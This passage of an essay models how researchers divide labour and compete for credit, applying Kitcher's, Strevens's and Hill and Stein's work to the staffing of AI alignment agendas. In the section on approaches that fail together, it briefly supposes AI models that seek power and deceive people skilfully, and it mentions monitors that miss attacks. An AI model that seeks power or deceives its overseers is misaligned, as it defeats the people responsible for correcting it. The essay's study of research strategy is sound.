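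Kitcher then imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it is equally likely to win, so each chemist's chance is *p*(*n*)/*n*, the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. When all 12 use X-rays, each has a 5 per cent chance. The first to switch to models raises their chance to 8 per cent, and the second goes from 5.3 to 6.7 per cent. A third switch would leave that chemist's chance unchanged at 5.7 per cent, so the community settles with 10 on X-rays and 2 on models, or 9 and 3. The selfish chemists do better than the high-minded ones, and almost as well as a perfect planner.

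The result depends on how the prize works. The calculation above awards a separate prize for each method, even when both succeed. If there is only one prize, and each method is equally likely to win it when both succeed, the chemists settle at 11 to 1. *Mechanisms for misallocating scientific credit* considers a more general case, in which projects vary in importance and difficulty. It finds that when successful researchers on a project share its credit equally, people who seek credit will in general choose a mix of projects that isn't the best for society. Giving some people or projects more credit than they deserve can improve the mix.

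Ambition works badly when a method needs several people before it achieves much. In another of Kitcher's cases, progress is slow at first, then speeds up, then levels off. Suppose each method reaches its ceiling with four people, and that with fewer its chance of success is

ceiling × (3*n*²/16 − *n*³/32)

The chance of success is at most 60 per cent with X-rays and 30 per cent with models. If all 12 chemists use X-rays, each has a 5 per cent chance of the prize. A single chemist who switched to models would have only a 4.7 per cent chance, so nobody switches. Two who switched together would have 7.5 per cent each. If four switched, the community's chance of success would rise from 60 to 90 per cent, given Kitcher's assumption that the methods never both succeed. He suggests that laboratory heads can solve this problem, because their students move with them.

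### Paying only for the first success

Scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever publishes it first, and give little or nothing to someone who makes it independently a month later. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) defends this priority rule as a way of allocating researchers, although it seems unfair to people who did equally good work. Once someone has found the structure of a molecule, finding it again brings society little extra benefit, so rewarding the second discovery would attract people to work of little value. Under the priority rule, researchers have to consider how likely a programme is to succeed before its rivals. This favours the most promising programme, as the single prize did when it moved the chemists to 11 to 1. In that example the rule favours the leading programme slightly too much, but the community still does better than if everyone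 worked on X-rays.

Strevens's argument works only if later successes add little. Researchers must also have a rough idea of each programme's prospects and of how many people are working on it. Kitcher admits that it is unrealistic to suppose they know the exact chances, but thinks they can often tell when a method has too many people or too few. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) identifies another assumption, that published findings will hold up when someone repeats the work. The priority rule discourages researchers from checking, because a replication is never first. In the later paper *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens says that if all goes well the priority rule should draw people away from fashionable ideas that already have too many followers, then investigates why it might not.

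His central assumption is doubtful for alignment. Nobody can yet test methods on a superintelligent system, so a second method that works for different reasons could be almost as valuable as the first, because developers could use each to check the other. A field that rewarded only the first apparent solution would give researchers too little reason to look for another.

### Followers and mavericks

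Kitcher's chemists know each method's chance of success before they choose. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, instead simulated researchers who must try an approach to learn how good it is. They represented a research topic as a landscape of 10,201 squares. Each square is one approach, which combines a question, instruments, analysis and background theory. A square's height represents the importance of what a researcher would learn from that approach. Most of the landscape is flat, with two hills.

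The simulated researchers follow one of three rules. "Controls" ignore everyone else and keep going while the ground rises. "Followers" look at the eight neighbouring squares and move to the highest one that somebody has already visited, if it is higher than their own. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited, and turn back if they start going downhill.

Ten mavericks found both summits in 99 per cent of runs, after 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95 per cent of runs, but half of the successful runs took more than 2,500 rounds. Ten followers never found both. Weisberg and Muldoon also measured the share of squares on the hills that a community visited. A community of 400 mavericks visited 90 per cent of them in 200 rounds, while 400 followers visited only 17 per cent in 1,000.

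They nevertheless concluded that the best community is probably a mixture, in which a few mavericks lead many followers to good areas. As evidence, they reported that adding ten mavericks raised the share from 7 to 15 per cent for 100 followers, and from 17 to 28 per cent for 400. But ten mavericks alone reached 12 per cent in the same time. Adding that to the results for followers alone gives 19 and 29 per cent, so the two groups achieved no more together than expected if they had ignored each other. The case for a mixture depends instead on an assumption from outside the model, that a maverick costs more than a follower because followers can borrow techniques and equipment.

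Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson found further errors in 2015. The program did not follow the published rule for followers. It let them move to visited squares of the same height as their own, so on flat ground they circled along old paths. Correcting this error makes followers do much better. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson also showed that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy, and that learning from others may help little on a rugged landscape with many small peaks. They concluded that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown any benefit from mixing strategies.

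Johanna Thoma defended part of the original idea in the same year. She thought it implausible that researchers could see and move only one square at a time, so she built a model in which they could see and move further. Some sought approaches unlike anyone else's, while others worked close to existing results. Communities with both kinds of researcher did better than communities with only one, as long as researchers were flexible enough to change approach and knew enough about work unlike their own. Alignment may not meet those conditions, because an engineer would have to learn a lot of mathematics to move into agent foundations.

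All the landscape results depend on features that real research lacks. In Weisberg and Muldoon's version, scientists can try an approach in one round without using any resources, they always learn its true importance, and they all agree on what is important. An alignment researcher can spend years on an approach and still not know how important it is.

### The benefit of talking less

Researchers can also lose useful diversity by sharing results too freely. In simulations published in 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman modeled researchers choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. In each round, they used the method that looked better so far, then revised their opinions based on their own results and those of their contacts. Communities where everyone saw all the results agreed sooner, but they were more likely to agree on the worse method. After unlucky early results, everyone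 could abandon the better method, and nobody would then collect the evidence needed to correct the mistake.

Suppose an early trial has a 20 per cent chance of making the better method look worse. If five groups all rely on one famous trial, there is a 20 per cent chance that they all abandon the better method. If each group relies on its own trial, the chance that all five abandon it is about 0.03 per cent. But the groups may then disagree for a long time, and some will keep using the worse method.

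Zollman found that stubborn researchers can have the same good effect as limited communication, although a community with both may take far too long to agree. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reported in 2017 that limited communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small samples and two methods of nearly equal quality. When evidence is plentiful, researchers do better if they share everything.

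Alignment has few researchers and ambiguous evidence, so it may be the kind of field where Zollman's effect occurs. Many of them read the same forum, and many interpretability teams adopted sparse autoencoders at about the same time. A funder could counter the effect without limiting what researchers publish, by asking one group to keep working on an approach for a fixed number of years after most others have left it.

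### How alignment researchers are spread

Arb Research's 2025 catalogue estimates the number of full-time-equivalent staff for most of the agendas it lists. The numbers are uneven across agendas.

| Approach | Estimated staff |
|---|---|
| Training methods (iterative alignment) | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 |
| Filters and monitors around a model | 100 or more |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar tools | 50–100 |
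| Reading a model's written reasoning | 10–100 |
| AI with mathematical safety guarantees | 10–100 |
| Control | 5–50 |
| Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |
| Theory of how minds form concepts (natural abstractions) | 1–10 |
| Mathematical learning theory of aligned agents | 3 |

These figures are very rough. The ranges are so wide that control could have anywhere from a twentieth to five times as many people as mathematical guarantees. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They let the same person count under several agendas, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. The estimates cover the year to November 2025 and leave out later moves between agendas. Some entries also contained mistakes. The research company AE Studio complained that the first version of its entry listed three of its papers under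 titles that did not exist, and the compilers have since replaced those titles.

Even so, between 10 and 200 times as many people work on reverse engineering as on natural abstractions. In Kitcher's model, when methods respond quickly to extra people, prize-seekers spread themselves roughly in proportion to the methods' chances of success. If alignment researchers spread themselves this way, they would have to think reverse engineering at least ten times as likely to succeed as natural abstractions. Some may think so, but the numbers also reflect which companies are hiring and what newcomers already know how to do.

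The models support keeping a few people on every serious approach more than they support any particular ratio. In the example with 12 chemists, the first person on the neglected method was the most valuable. But if a method needs a critical mass of researchers, three people may be too few to achieve anything, and a funder would do better to pay for a team of ten or not fund the method at all.

Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. If they can't, a community that splits its researchers between two methods may finish both and have no way to tell which one works. To get the full benefit of dividing their labour, alignment researchers therefore need some people to work on how to compare the results.

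### Approaches that fail together

Splitting the 12 chemists helps because models can succeed when X-rays fail. If models could succeed only when X-rays also did, the 9 to 3 split would give 55 per cent instead of 63, and all 12 chemists should use X-rays. Muldoon (2013), in *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, reviews the main models of how scientists divide their work and attributes many of the benefits to differences among the researchers, so a community gains little if their projects differ only in name.

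Suppose two alignment approaches each have a 50 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 75 per cent. Now suppose both need the same assumption to be true, for instance that powerful systems will reason in ways people can read. The assumption has a 60 per cent chance of being true, and if it is, each approach works five times out of six. Each still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now

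0.6 × (1 − 1/6 × 1/6) = 58 per cent

Adding more such approaches can never raise the field's chance of success above 60 per cent. Replacing one of them with an independent approach that has only a 20 per cent chance of success would raise it to 60 per cent. An approach that most researchers consider unpromising can therefore be a better addition than another popular one.

Counting agendas can overstate the diversity of research because several agendas may share an assumption. Arb Research's catalogue lists 14 agendas under interpretability. One small group in the catalogue argues that many interpretability tools would not transfer if later AI ran on a different computing substrate, in which case much of this work could fail at once. Other agendas, such as iterative alignment, do not try to read a network's internal activity but rest on shared assumptions of their own.

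The catalogue also labels many agendas with an assumed difficulty of alignment. "Worst-case" agendas, such as control and debate, are meant to help even if models seek power and deceive people skilfully. Sparse autoencoders are labelled "average". Funders could use these labels to check whether their projects would all fail in the same circumstances. However, the labels are the compilers' guesses, and two worst-case agendas can still share another weakness.

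### Partial solutions that have to combine

Kitcher's chemists need only one method to work. If they needed both, for example because each revealed half of the molecule, their chance of success would be the product of the two methods' chances.

| Chemists on X-rays | Chemists on models | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 7.6% |
| 9 | 3 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 6 | 11.5% |

The best split is now even, although models are still half as likely to work. The ceilings of 80 and 40 per cent multiply every row by the same amount, so the best row depends only on how quickly each method responds to extra people. Chemists who receive credit for completing their own half would still settle at 10 to 2 or 9 to 3, so ambition now leaves the harder half short of people. Peirce's rule for complementary kinds of knowledge was meant to prevent this same weakness.

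Some alignment work must solve several problems to succeed. Arb Research's entry on debate lists three things the approach should provide: help for people who supervise strong systems, explanations that match a system's true reasoning, and ways to expose failures that don't occur in normal use. It describes them as necessary but probably not sufficient. If researchers achieved the first but ignored the second, they would not have a safe system.

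Other partial solutions are layers of defence, where one layer can be enough to stop an attack. If three monitors each miss 20 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8 per cent of attacks get past all three. But if they all miss the same attacks, the second and third add nothing. Researchers need to know whether their approaches are alternatives, layers or necessary parts before they can say which ones have too few people.

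### Working to a deadline

Kitcher assumes that the methods' relative chances of success don't depend on how much time researchers have. In alignment they probably do, since researchers can test a monitoring tool within months, while a theory of agents might be useless for a decade and then very valuable. A field that expects powerful AI in three years should rank its approaches differently from one that expects it in twenty.

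A deadline can also make it better to concentrate researchers on one method. In the community of 12 with ceilings of 60 and 30 per cent, *k* was 0.1 and the best plan put nine or ten people on the better method. If a shorter deadline halves what each person contributes, *k* falls to 0.05 and *kN* falls to 0.6. Because 0.6 is less than ln 2 (about 0.69), everyone should now use the better method.

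Kitcher's model of choosing between theories leads to a similar conclusion. Two theories have chances *q*₁ and *q*₂ of being true. A community that puts everyone on the likelier theory gains *u*₁ if it is right and loses *u*₁ if it is wrong. One that divides its people gains a smaller amount, *u*₂, if the true theory overcomes its problems and settles the dispute, which happens with probability *p*. Dividing is better when

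*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

If the theories have chances of 60 and 40 per cent and *p* is 50 per cent, the community should divide if *u*₂ is more than 40 per cent of *u*₁. When a late answer is worth very little, *u*₂ is small, and the community should commit to its best guess.

However, alignment researchers don't know how long they have, which is a reason to spread them over different approaches. Suppose powerful AI is equally likely to arrive in 3 years or in 15, and a funder can support two teams. On a quick approach, one team has a 40 per cent chance of success by either date, and two teams have a 50 per cent chance. A team on a slow approach has no chance in 3 years but a 70 per cent chance in 15. If the funder puts one team on each approach, and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 per cent if AI arrives early and 82 per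 cent if it arrives late. The average is 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if both teams take the quick approach. The slow team is therefore worth funding even though there is an even chance that AI will arrive before it can finish. Putting both teams on the quick approach would be better only if the chance of an early arrival were above about 76 per cent.

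## Credit for being first

Kitcher and Strevens argued that the desire for credit can spread researchers across rival methods. It can also lead them to rush, crowd into the same problems and hide their work from each other. Economists have measured the rushing in one field, protein structure research, but nobody appears to have measured any of these effects in alignment.

### Why scientists fight over priority

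In 1957 Robert Merton gave a lecture on quarrels about who discovered something first, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over calculus. He argued that these are disputes about property. Once scientists publish a result, anyone can use it without asking or paying, and all they still own is "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in producing it. Merton didn't think vanity explained the quarrels, because modest scientists also took part, and so did friends who had nothing to gain. In his view, the friends joined in because they thought somebody had broken the rules.

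The arrangement rewards people for finding something new and for publishing it promptly. Charles Darwin wrote out his theory of natural selection in 1844 but was still gathering evidence in June 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript with much the same idea. Darwin's friends presented both men's work at a meeting on 1 July, and the next year Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, which he considered an abstract of a much longer book he never finished. Without a rival, he might have taken years longer to publish.

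Naturalists attached to each species the name of whoever first described it. Darwin complained that this put "a premium on hasty and careless work", as Hill and Stein recall in *Race to the Bottom* (2025).

Merton later proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. The 1961 passage is in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. The words "in principle" make the claim hard to refute, but a scientist who believes it has good reason to worry about rivals.

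### How important projects become rushed ones

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, economists who also worked on the pivot penalty, turned Darwin's complaint into a model. In the model, two scientists have the same idea. Each must first invest time and money in the project, and investing more raises the chance of getting it started. A scientist who gets it started then decides how long to work before publishing. Neither knows whether or when the other has started.

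Let *P* be the project's potential, meaning its value if someone carries it out perfectly, and *m* the time a scientist spends on it. Its quality *Q*(*m*) rises with time, more and more slowly, towards 1. Whoever publishes first receives a share θ₁ of the project's value, and the other receives a smaller share θ₂. If π is the chance of being first, a scientist who has started can expect

e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

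where the first term reduces the value of rewards that arrive later. Working longer raises *Q* but lowers π.

Because *P* multiplies everything else, it has no direct effect on the best value of *m*. A scientist without rivals would take as much care over a minor problem as over an important one. Potential affects care only through competition: scientists invest more in starting a promising project, so they are more likely to have a rival and publish sooner to avoid losing. The most important projects therefore end up with the lowest quality.

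In this invented example, a scientist can publish after 6 months at 70 per cent of the possible quality, or after 12 months at 90 per cent. A rival, if there is one, publishes first 25 per cent of the time against the quick version and 75 per cent of the time against the slow one. Whoever publishes second gets 41 per cent of the credit the same work would have earned if published first. The table shows expected credit, without discounting, as a share of what a perfect version would earn with no rival.

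| Chance that there is a rival | Publish after 6 months | Publish after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 57% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 72% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The scientist should hurry once the chance of a rival passes about 68 per cent.

### Evidence from proteins

Hill and Stein tested the model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. To find a structure, biologists usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and adjust a model of the atoms until it fits the pattern the X-rays make. Extra months of work can produce a better crystal or a closer fit. The archive calculates or checks several measures of each structure's quality. Few other sciences have such measures, which let researchers compare the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein.

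Hill and Stein estimated a structure's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts available before anyone had solved it, such as the protein's type and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, a rise of only four percentage points from about 6 per cent. Their teams finished more than two months sooner, but the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure to around the 24th percentile on a bell curve.

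The drop in quality also appeared when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same senior researcher, which suggests that it isn't just due to careless scientists preferring famous proteins. Adjusting for a protein's size, a fair guide to its difficulty, reduced the estimate by only about a tenth, so the drop doesn't seem to occur mainly because important proteins are harder to work on.

A stronger test uses structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that solve a wide variety of structures to make related ones easier for other scientists to solve. Only 19 per cent of their structures in the sample led to a journal article, compared with 83 per cent of everyone else's, so they had less reason to care about being first. If important proteins are harder in some way that nobody recorded, these groups should find them harder too.

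Quality also fell as potential rose among the structural genomics groups, but much less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They found that competition also shortened work on high-potential structures by more than four months. The two kinds of team did equally good work on low-potential structures. The comparison isn't perfect, because structural genomics groups generally chose simpler proteins. They may also have cared somewhat about priority, in which case 0.4 is too low.

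These groups also took about a year less than other teams on average, partly because they seldom had an article to write. Their work suggests that speed isn't harmful in itself. They published structures quickly because other people needed them. Other teams waited to publish until they had an article, and then hurried most on the proteins that needed the most care.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied its details. Those who expected to publish in a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72 per cent, and those who expected a middling journal put it at 57 per cent. In the invented example above, hurrying becomes worthwhile at a probability between these two figures. Biologists who were told that a rival was likely planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17, and scored 3.4 per cent lower on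 a list of checks they would make before submitting. The fall in care is small compared with the fall in time, but people may be reluctant to admit that they would skip a check.

Results for 8,237 researchers in structural biology and other fields, from ecology to social psychology, were mostly in the same direction. But structural biologists associated important projects with rivals more strongly than researchers in the other fields did, so the effect is probably weaker in those fields than in the protein results.

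Other biologists later improved the structures, closing about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Someone who needs a structure to design a drug also has to wait for the better version.

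### Losing costs less than scientists fear

How much scientists should hurry depends on what they lose by coming second. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), the same economists looked for cases where two teams independently deposited the same structure before either result became public. The archive keeps deposits hidden until release, usually for two to six months, so neither team could have copied the other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races, which involved about 5 per cent of all projects.

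Papers that lost the race to publish first received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners, or 44 per cent of each pair's combined total. Economists had often assumed a less even split, with the winner taking everything. Most of the loss came from publishing in a less prestigious journal. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only 4 per cent.

In a survey, structural biologists expected much worse. They predicted that a losing paper would get 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner. They also put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27 per cent, but in the archive it was about 3 per cent, or 8 per cent for projects more like the one in the survey question.

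The 41 per cent in the invented example comes from this survey. With the measured loss of 21 per cent, the scientist should take the full 12 months even if there is certainly a rival. Part of the rush may therefore come from a mistake that better information could correct. But papers that came out about eight months behind lost around half, while those within a month of each other did equally well, so a scientist who is sure of having a rival and expects to finish far behind may still be right to hurry.

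The effect of finishing first or second also varied with scientists' standing. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it received 65 per cent of the citations. When the little-known laboratory won, it received only 46 per cent, less than the team it had beaten. The quality of the structures was about the same, so readers and editors seem to give credit partly for reputation. Among scientists who lost, citations to later work fell by 34 per cent for beginners, compared with 16 per cent for experienced scientists.

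Losing a race may have moved some scientists from a question that had just been answered to one that was still open. Teams that learned of a rival's structure before depositing their own took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already deposited. They also added more proteins, and their titles mentioned structure less often and function or mechanism more often. The comparison leaves out teams that gave up altogether.

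### Crowded problems and quick ones

The protein studies mainly measure how carefully scientists work on a problem, but credit can also affect which problem they choose. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows mathematically that competition draws too many people to the most rewarding problems, because each newcomer considers their own chance of solving the problem first but ignores how much they reduce everyone else's.

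Suppose ten researchers can each work on one famous problem, worth 100, or on one of many ordinary problems, where a researcher produces 10 on average. With *n* people on the famous problem, the chance of solving it is *n*/(*n* + 2), and each is equally likely to get the credit, so each can expect 100/(*n* + 2). The total is highest with three people on it, at 60 + 70 = 130. But researchers who choose for themselves can keep joining until there are eight, when each expects 10. The total is then 80 + 20 = 100, the same as if all ten had worked on ordinary problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani's model has the same extreme result, in which competition wastes all the extra value of the better problems.

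The same force put slightly too many of Kitcher's 12 chemists on the leading method. Ambition looked useful in that example because the alternative was for everyone to choose that method, but it looks worse here because the comparison is with an ideal plan.

The example leaves out time. In a 2017 draft, Hopenhayn and Squintani attribute the underlying trouble to nobody owning an unsolved problem. Such a problem will still be valuable next year, but a researcher who waits may lose it to someone else. Competitors therefore tackle good problems too soon, and the ones left over are worse than they would be under the best plan. This part of the argument is weaker for alignment, because a problem left until after powerful AI arrives may then be worth nothing.

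Competition can also favour quick problems. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) models companies that race to make easy discoveries of little value because a rival could make them first. In the model, companies also work on some difficult inventions because they can keep more of the profit from them. Prizes and patents may not fix either problem, because they reward people for what they discovered, regardless of what they could have discovered instead. An alignment funder that rewards good results has the same difficulty, because it sees the papers that came out but not the more useful projects that the same people passed over.

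Both models concern companies competing for profit, so they apply to scientific credit only by analogy. The protein data offer modest support. University and industry teams worked on proteins with an average of 6.7 earlier papers, compared with 2.2 for structural genomics groups. But funders had told the structural genomics groups to cover neglected proteins, so the difference shows how instructions can change which proteins get studied rather than what scientists would choose if they stopped caring about credit.

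### Secrecy, and remedies that conflict

A scientist who fears a rival has a reason to hide unfinished work. In the survey for *Scooped!*, 80 per cent of structural biologists said they rarely or never shared a preprint, a version of a paper released before a journal accepts it. Secrecy can then make the other two problems worse, since people who can't see what others are doing are more likely to duplicate it and to worry about rivals who may not exist.

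Structural biologists once had a custom that when a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, others would leave that protein alone. The team could then take its time solving the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarce.

Some journals will now consider a paper even if a rival's came out in the past few months. Scientists lose less by coming second, so they have less reason to rush or keep their work secret. But this also makes a crowded problem safer to join, which weakens the benefit that Strevens saw in the priority rule. A field that wants more careful research and fewer researchers on each popular problem will need more than one remedy.

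### How alignment researchers get credit

Alignment researchers publish differently from structural biologists. Most papers appear as preprints, and many ideas appear first as forum posts, sometimes when the work has hardly begun. A dated post lets a researcher claim an idea and then develop it carefully. Others can also see from the post that somebody is already working on the problem, as they could from a crystal announcement. But if readers give credit for the first post, researchers may just race at an earlier stage, to post half-tested ideas.

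Deadlines also make researchers hurry. The three largest machine-learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, usually take submissions around January, May and September. A team that misses one deadline waits about four months for the next, so it would hurry in the last week even if it had no rivals. But a team has less to gain from finishing a month early, because its competitors' papers will appear at the same conference. ICLR has also told reviewers to treat papers published in the previous four months as contemporaneous, which protects authors much as a journal's grace period does.

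A frontier lab that publishes safety tests alongside a new model has to finish them by the launch date, whether or not anyone else is studying the same question. It can publish on its own website without waiting for reviewers and reach many more readers than an unknown group. If attention in alignment works as it does in structural biology, a famous lab could publish second and still get most of the credit.

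Labs also keep some methods private to protect their products, and MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Both choices can be explained without a fear of losing credit, so changing how the field gives credit would do little to make such work public.

Many alignment researchers say they care more about preventing a catastrophe than about recognition. Someone who cared only about the outcome should be pleased if a rival solved the problem first, and would avoid a crowded problem unless an extra person could help. They would behave more like the structural genomics groups than like ordinary biologists. But researchers with that motive still need jobs and grants. Wentworth's Bob keeps his funding because his results are visible, whatever his motives, and a newcomer who loses a race may have nothing else to show a funder. Nelson's survey found that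 personal gain and importance to society are separate motives, so a researcher can want both to help the world and to be first.

### Two sparse autoencoder papers

The best-known case of parallel discovery in interpretability dates from autumn 2023. On 15 September, Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues posted a paper showing that sparse autoencoders could find understandable components in small language models. Most of the team worked outside the frontier labs. Nineteen days later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied the same idea to a single-layer model in much greater detail.

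The teams had access to each other's ideas. In 2022, Anthropic researchers had described the theory of superposition and suggested looking for a larger set of components to get around the problem. That December, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues posted an interim report on a forum, with early results from sparse autoencoders on artificial data. Sharkey then became one of Cunningham's co-authors. This fits Merton's view of discovery fairly well, because several people could take the next step once the problem and a likely method were public.

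The model of a secret race fits this case badly. Cunningham and his colleagues posted results on a forum in June and July 2023, months before their paper, so anyone could see roughly how far they had got. Nobody has shown that either team worked less carefully because of the other. In the protein data, papers that came out less than a month apart were cited equally often, so the order of publication may not have mattered much here either. Reputation may have mattered more. When the blogger Scott Alexander explained the discovery to a general audience that November, he wrote about Anthropic's paper.

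The second paper was also useful. The two teams studied different models and tested their components in different ways, so each paper made the other more credible. Strevens's defence of the priority rule assumes that a second discovery adds little, which fits this case poorly.

If competition did harm here, it was probably through crowding. Many teams took up sparse autoencoders over the following year and tried to improve a score that turned out not to be very informative. A model of crowded problems would predict something like this after two striking results, but it could also happen if teams were responding sensibly to a promising method. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether the later teams thought they could add something or mainly wanted to publish on a topic that readers had noticed.

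### When the analogy would hold

The protein results are only an analogy for alignment research until somebody measures that field directly. Hill and Stein name conditions a field must meet for their model to apply, and alignment research meets some better than others.

Scientists will all choose the same projects only if they agree on which ones are promising. Structural biologists have something close to a map of unsolved proteins. Alignment researchers can't agree on their core problems, which should weaken the effect across the field. They agree more within a specialty, especially after a famous result or when a respected researcher publishes a list of open problems. Such lists help newcomers find something to work on, but they may also lead several of them to choose the same problem at once.

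Researchers must also lose something by coming second. Forum posts, lenient conference rules and a sincere concern for the outcome should all reduce that loss. The large share of newcomers would increase it if they lose as much from being second as young biologists do.

Another assumption of the model is that more time produces better work. This is true of many experiments on AI models, where a team can use extra months to test more models, compare its method with simpler ones and repeat its runs. It is less true of agent foundations, where a result may depend on an insight that comes in a week or never. Hurrying would therefore damage the experiments more, although someone who expects to be judged soon may avoid agent foundations altogether.

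Mistakes may be easier to fix in alignment than in structural biology. If a team releases its code and uses a model that anyone can download, another team can add the missing comparison in days. Outsiders can't easily do this when the experiment used a company's unreleased model. The 3.1 years that biologists waited for a better structure would also be a long time in alignment, which may have only a few years left.

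Someone could measure the effect by adapting the protein studies. They would collect pairs of alignment papers that answered the same question within a few months of each other, then compare their citations and how many models, repeated runs and simpler methods each team had tried. Company researchers whose employers don't reward publication could take the place of the structural genomics groups. The hardest part would be judging quality, because alignment has no archive with a standard score for every result. A survey experiment would avoid that difficulty. Researchers would be told, at random, that a rival team on an imaginary project was likely or unlikely to exist, then asked how long they would work on the project and which checks they would make.

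## Central planning or independent choice

Researchers receive credit after they have chosen a problem, but funders and employers can influence the choice beforehand by deciding what to pay for. In central agenda setting, a few bodies decide what many researchers work on, while in distributed agenda setting, researchers decide for themselves, mostly in response to each other's results. British scientists argued over the two systems in the 1930s and 1940s, when some of them wanted to plan research for the public good. Alignment researchers work under a mixture of both.

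### Paying, choosing topics and directing work

People who argue about central control can mean different things by it. With central funding, a few bodies supply the money. With central choice of topics, a few bodies decide which subjects researchers should study. With central direction, somebody assigns tasks and moves people around as results come in.

A research system can centralize funding, topics or direction without centralizing the others. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, supports several hundred biologists and lets them choose their own problems. The structural genomics groups had to cover neglected proteins but ran their own experiments. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, centralized all three. An argument against directing researchers from above therefore does not necessarily apply to having one large funder.

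### Bernal's case for planning

The case for planned science came mainly from scientists on the left, above all the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) argued that hunger, war and much disease persisted only because people were tied to outdated political and economic systems. He thought serious, well-funded research could also deal with evils that seemed incurable. He called starving such research of money "but one step removed from the starving of man".

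The next year Bernal published a book with the same title, *The Social Function of Science*. One reviewer picked out his complaints that universities and institutes did not coordinate their research and that money was badly divided between fields. Bernal estimated that Britain spent only about 0.1 per cent of its national income on research and wanted it to spend several times as much.

According to Times Higher Education, the planners accepted that science "can never be administered as part of the civil service". They wanted people who knew science broadly and understood social needs to identify priorities, while balancing basic and applied research. Bernal thought scientists already worked together willingly for a common purpose, writing, "Not orders, but advice, determine action."

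Bernal's argument for central planning suits alignment better than it suits most sciences, because alignment research has a purpose outside itself. Researchers who follow their own interests may each leave a necessary problem to somebody else, as bacteriologists and geneticists did with bacterial sex. A planner who looks at the whole field is more likely to notice the gap. But in his essay, Bernal says little about how planners would learn which research would meet a need, and they could easily be wrong.

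### Polanyi's reply

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who worked in Manchester, became the planners' best-known opponent. He had visited the Soviet Union in 1935. Fehér writes in *Science and Liberalism* that Polanyi came back with a very poor opinion of its attempts to direct research. The Lysenko affair, in which the Soviet state backed a false theory of heredity and suppressed genetics, particularly horrified him.

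Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, asks how a group could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. If the helpers divide the pieces and work separately, few of the pieces in each share will fit together. Giving everyone a full copy of the puzzle is not much better than leaving it to one person. The group does best when everyone works on the same puzzle in sight of the others, because each piece a helper fits shows the rest what they can try next. An organiser who directed every move would limit the group to what one person could work out.

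Polanyi argues that scientists work in the same way, except that they follow each other's progress through publications instead of around a shared table. Each takes the step they are best able to take, given what others have found. He compares this to a market, where prices coordinate people who never meet. Nobody can plan the finished picture because nobody knows in advance what it will look like. He thinks central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill".

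His example of this unpredictability is a BBC radio programme in January 1945, on which he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had to say what practical use Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. If two well-informed people couldn't foresee the application then, Einstein could hardly have chosen his problem with it in mind forty years earlier.

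In Polanyi's account, scientists still answer to an authority, which he calls scientific opinion. It governs who gets a university post, what journals print and which projects receive grants. Each scientist can judge only their own and neighbouring fields, but these overlaps keep standards similar from astronomy to medicine. Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work, but he accepted this as necessary to keep out cranks. He didn't mind whether a few funders or many supplied the money, as long as they followed scientific opinion. He therefore objected to central choice of topics and central direction, but could accept central funding.

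He also had evidence. In 1945 the committee that distributed government money to British universities worried that they were following fashion and neglecting important subjects. It asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list the subjects that needed support. Polanyi helped to write the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. One proposal was for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody ever mentioned it to him at Manchester, where he was a professor of chemistry. After a year, the Society sent universities a letter with seven recommendations, but the letter seems to have had almost no effect.

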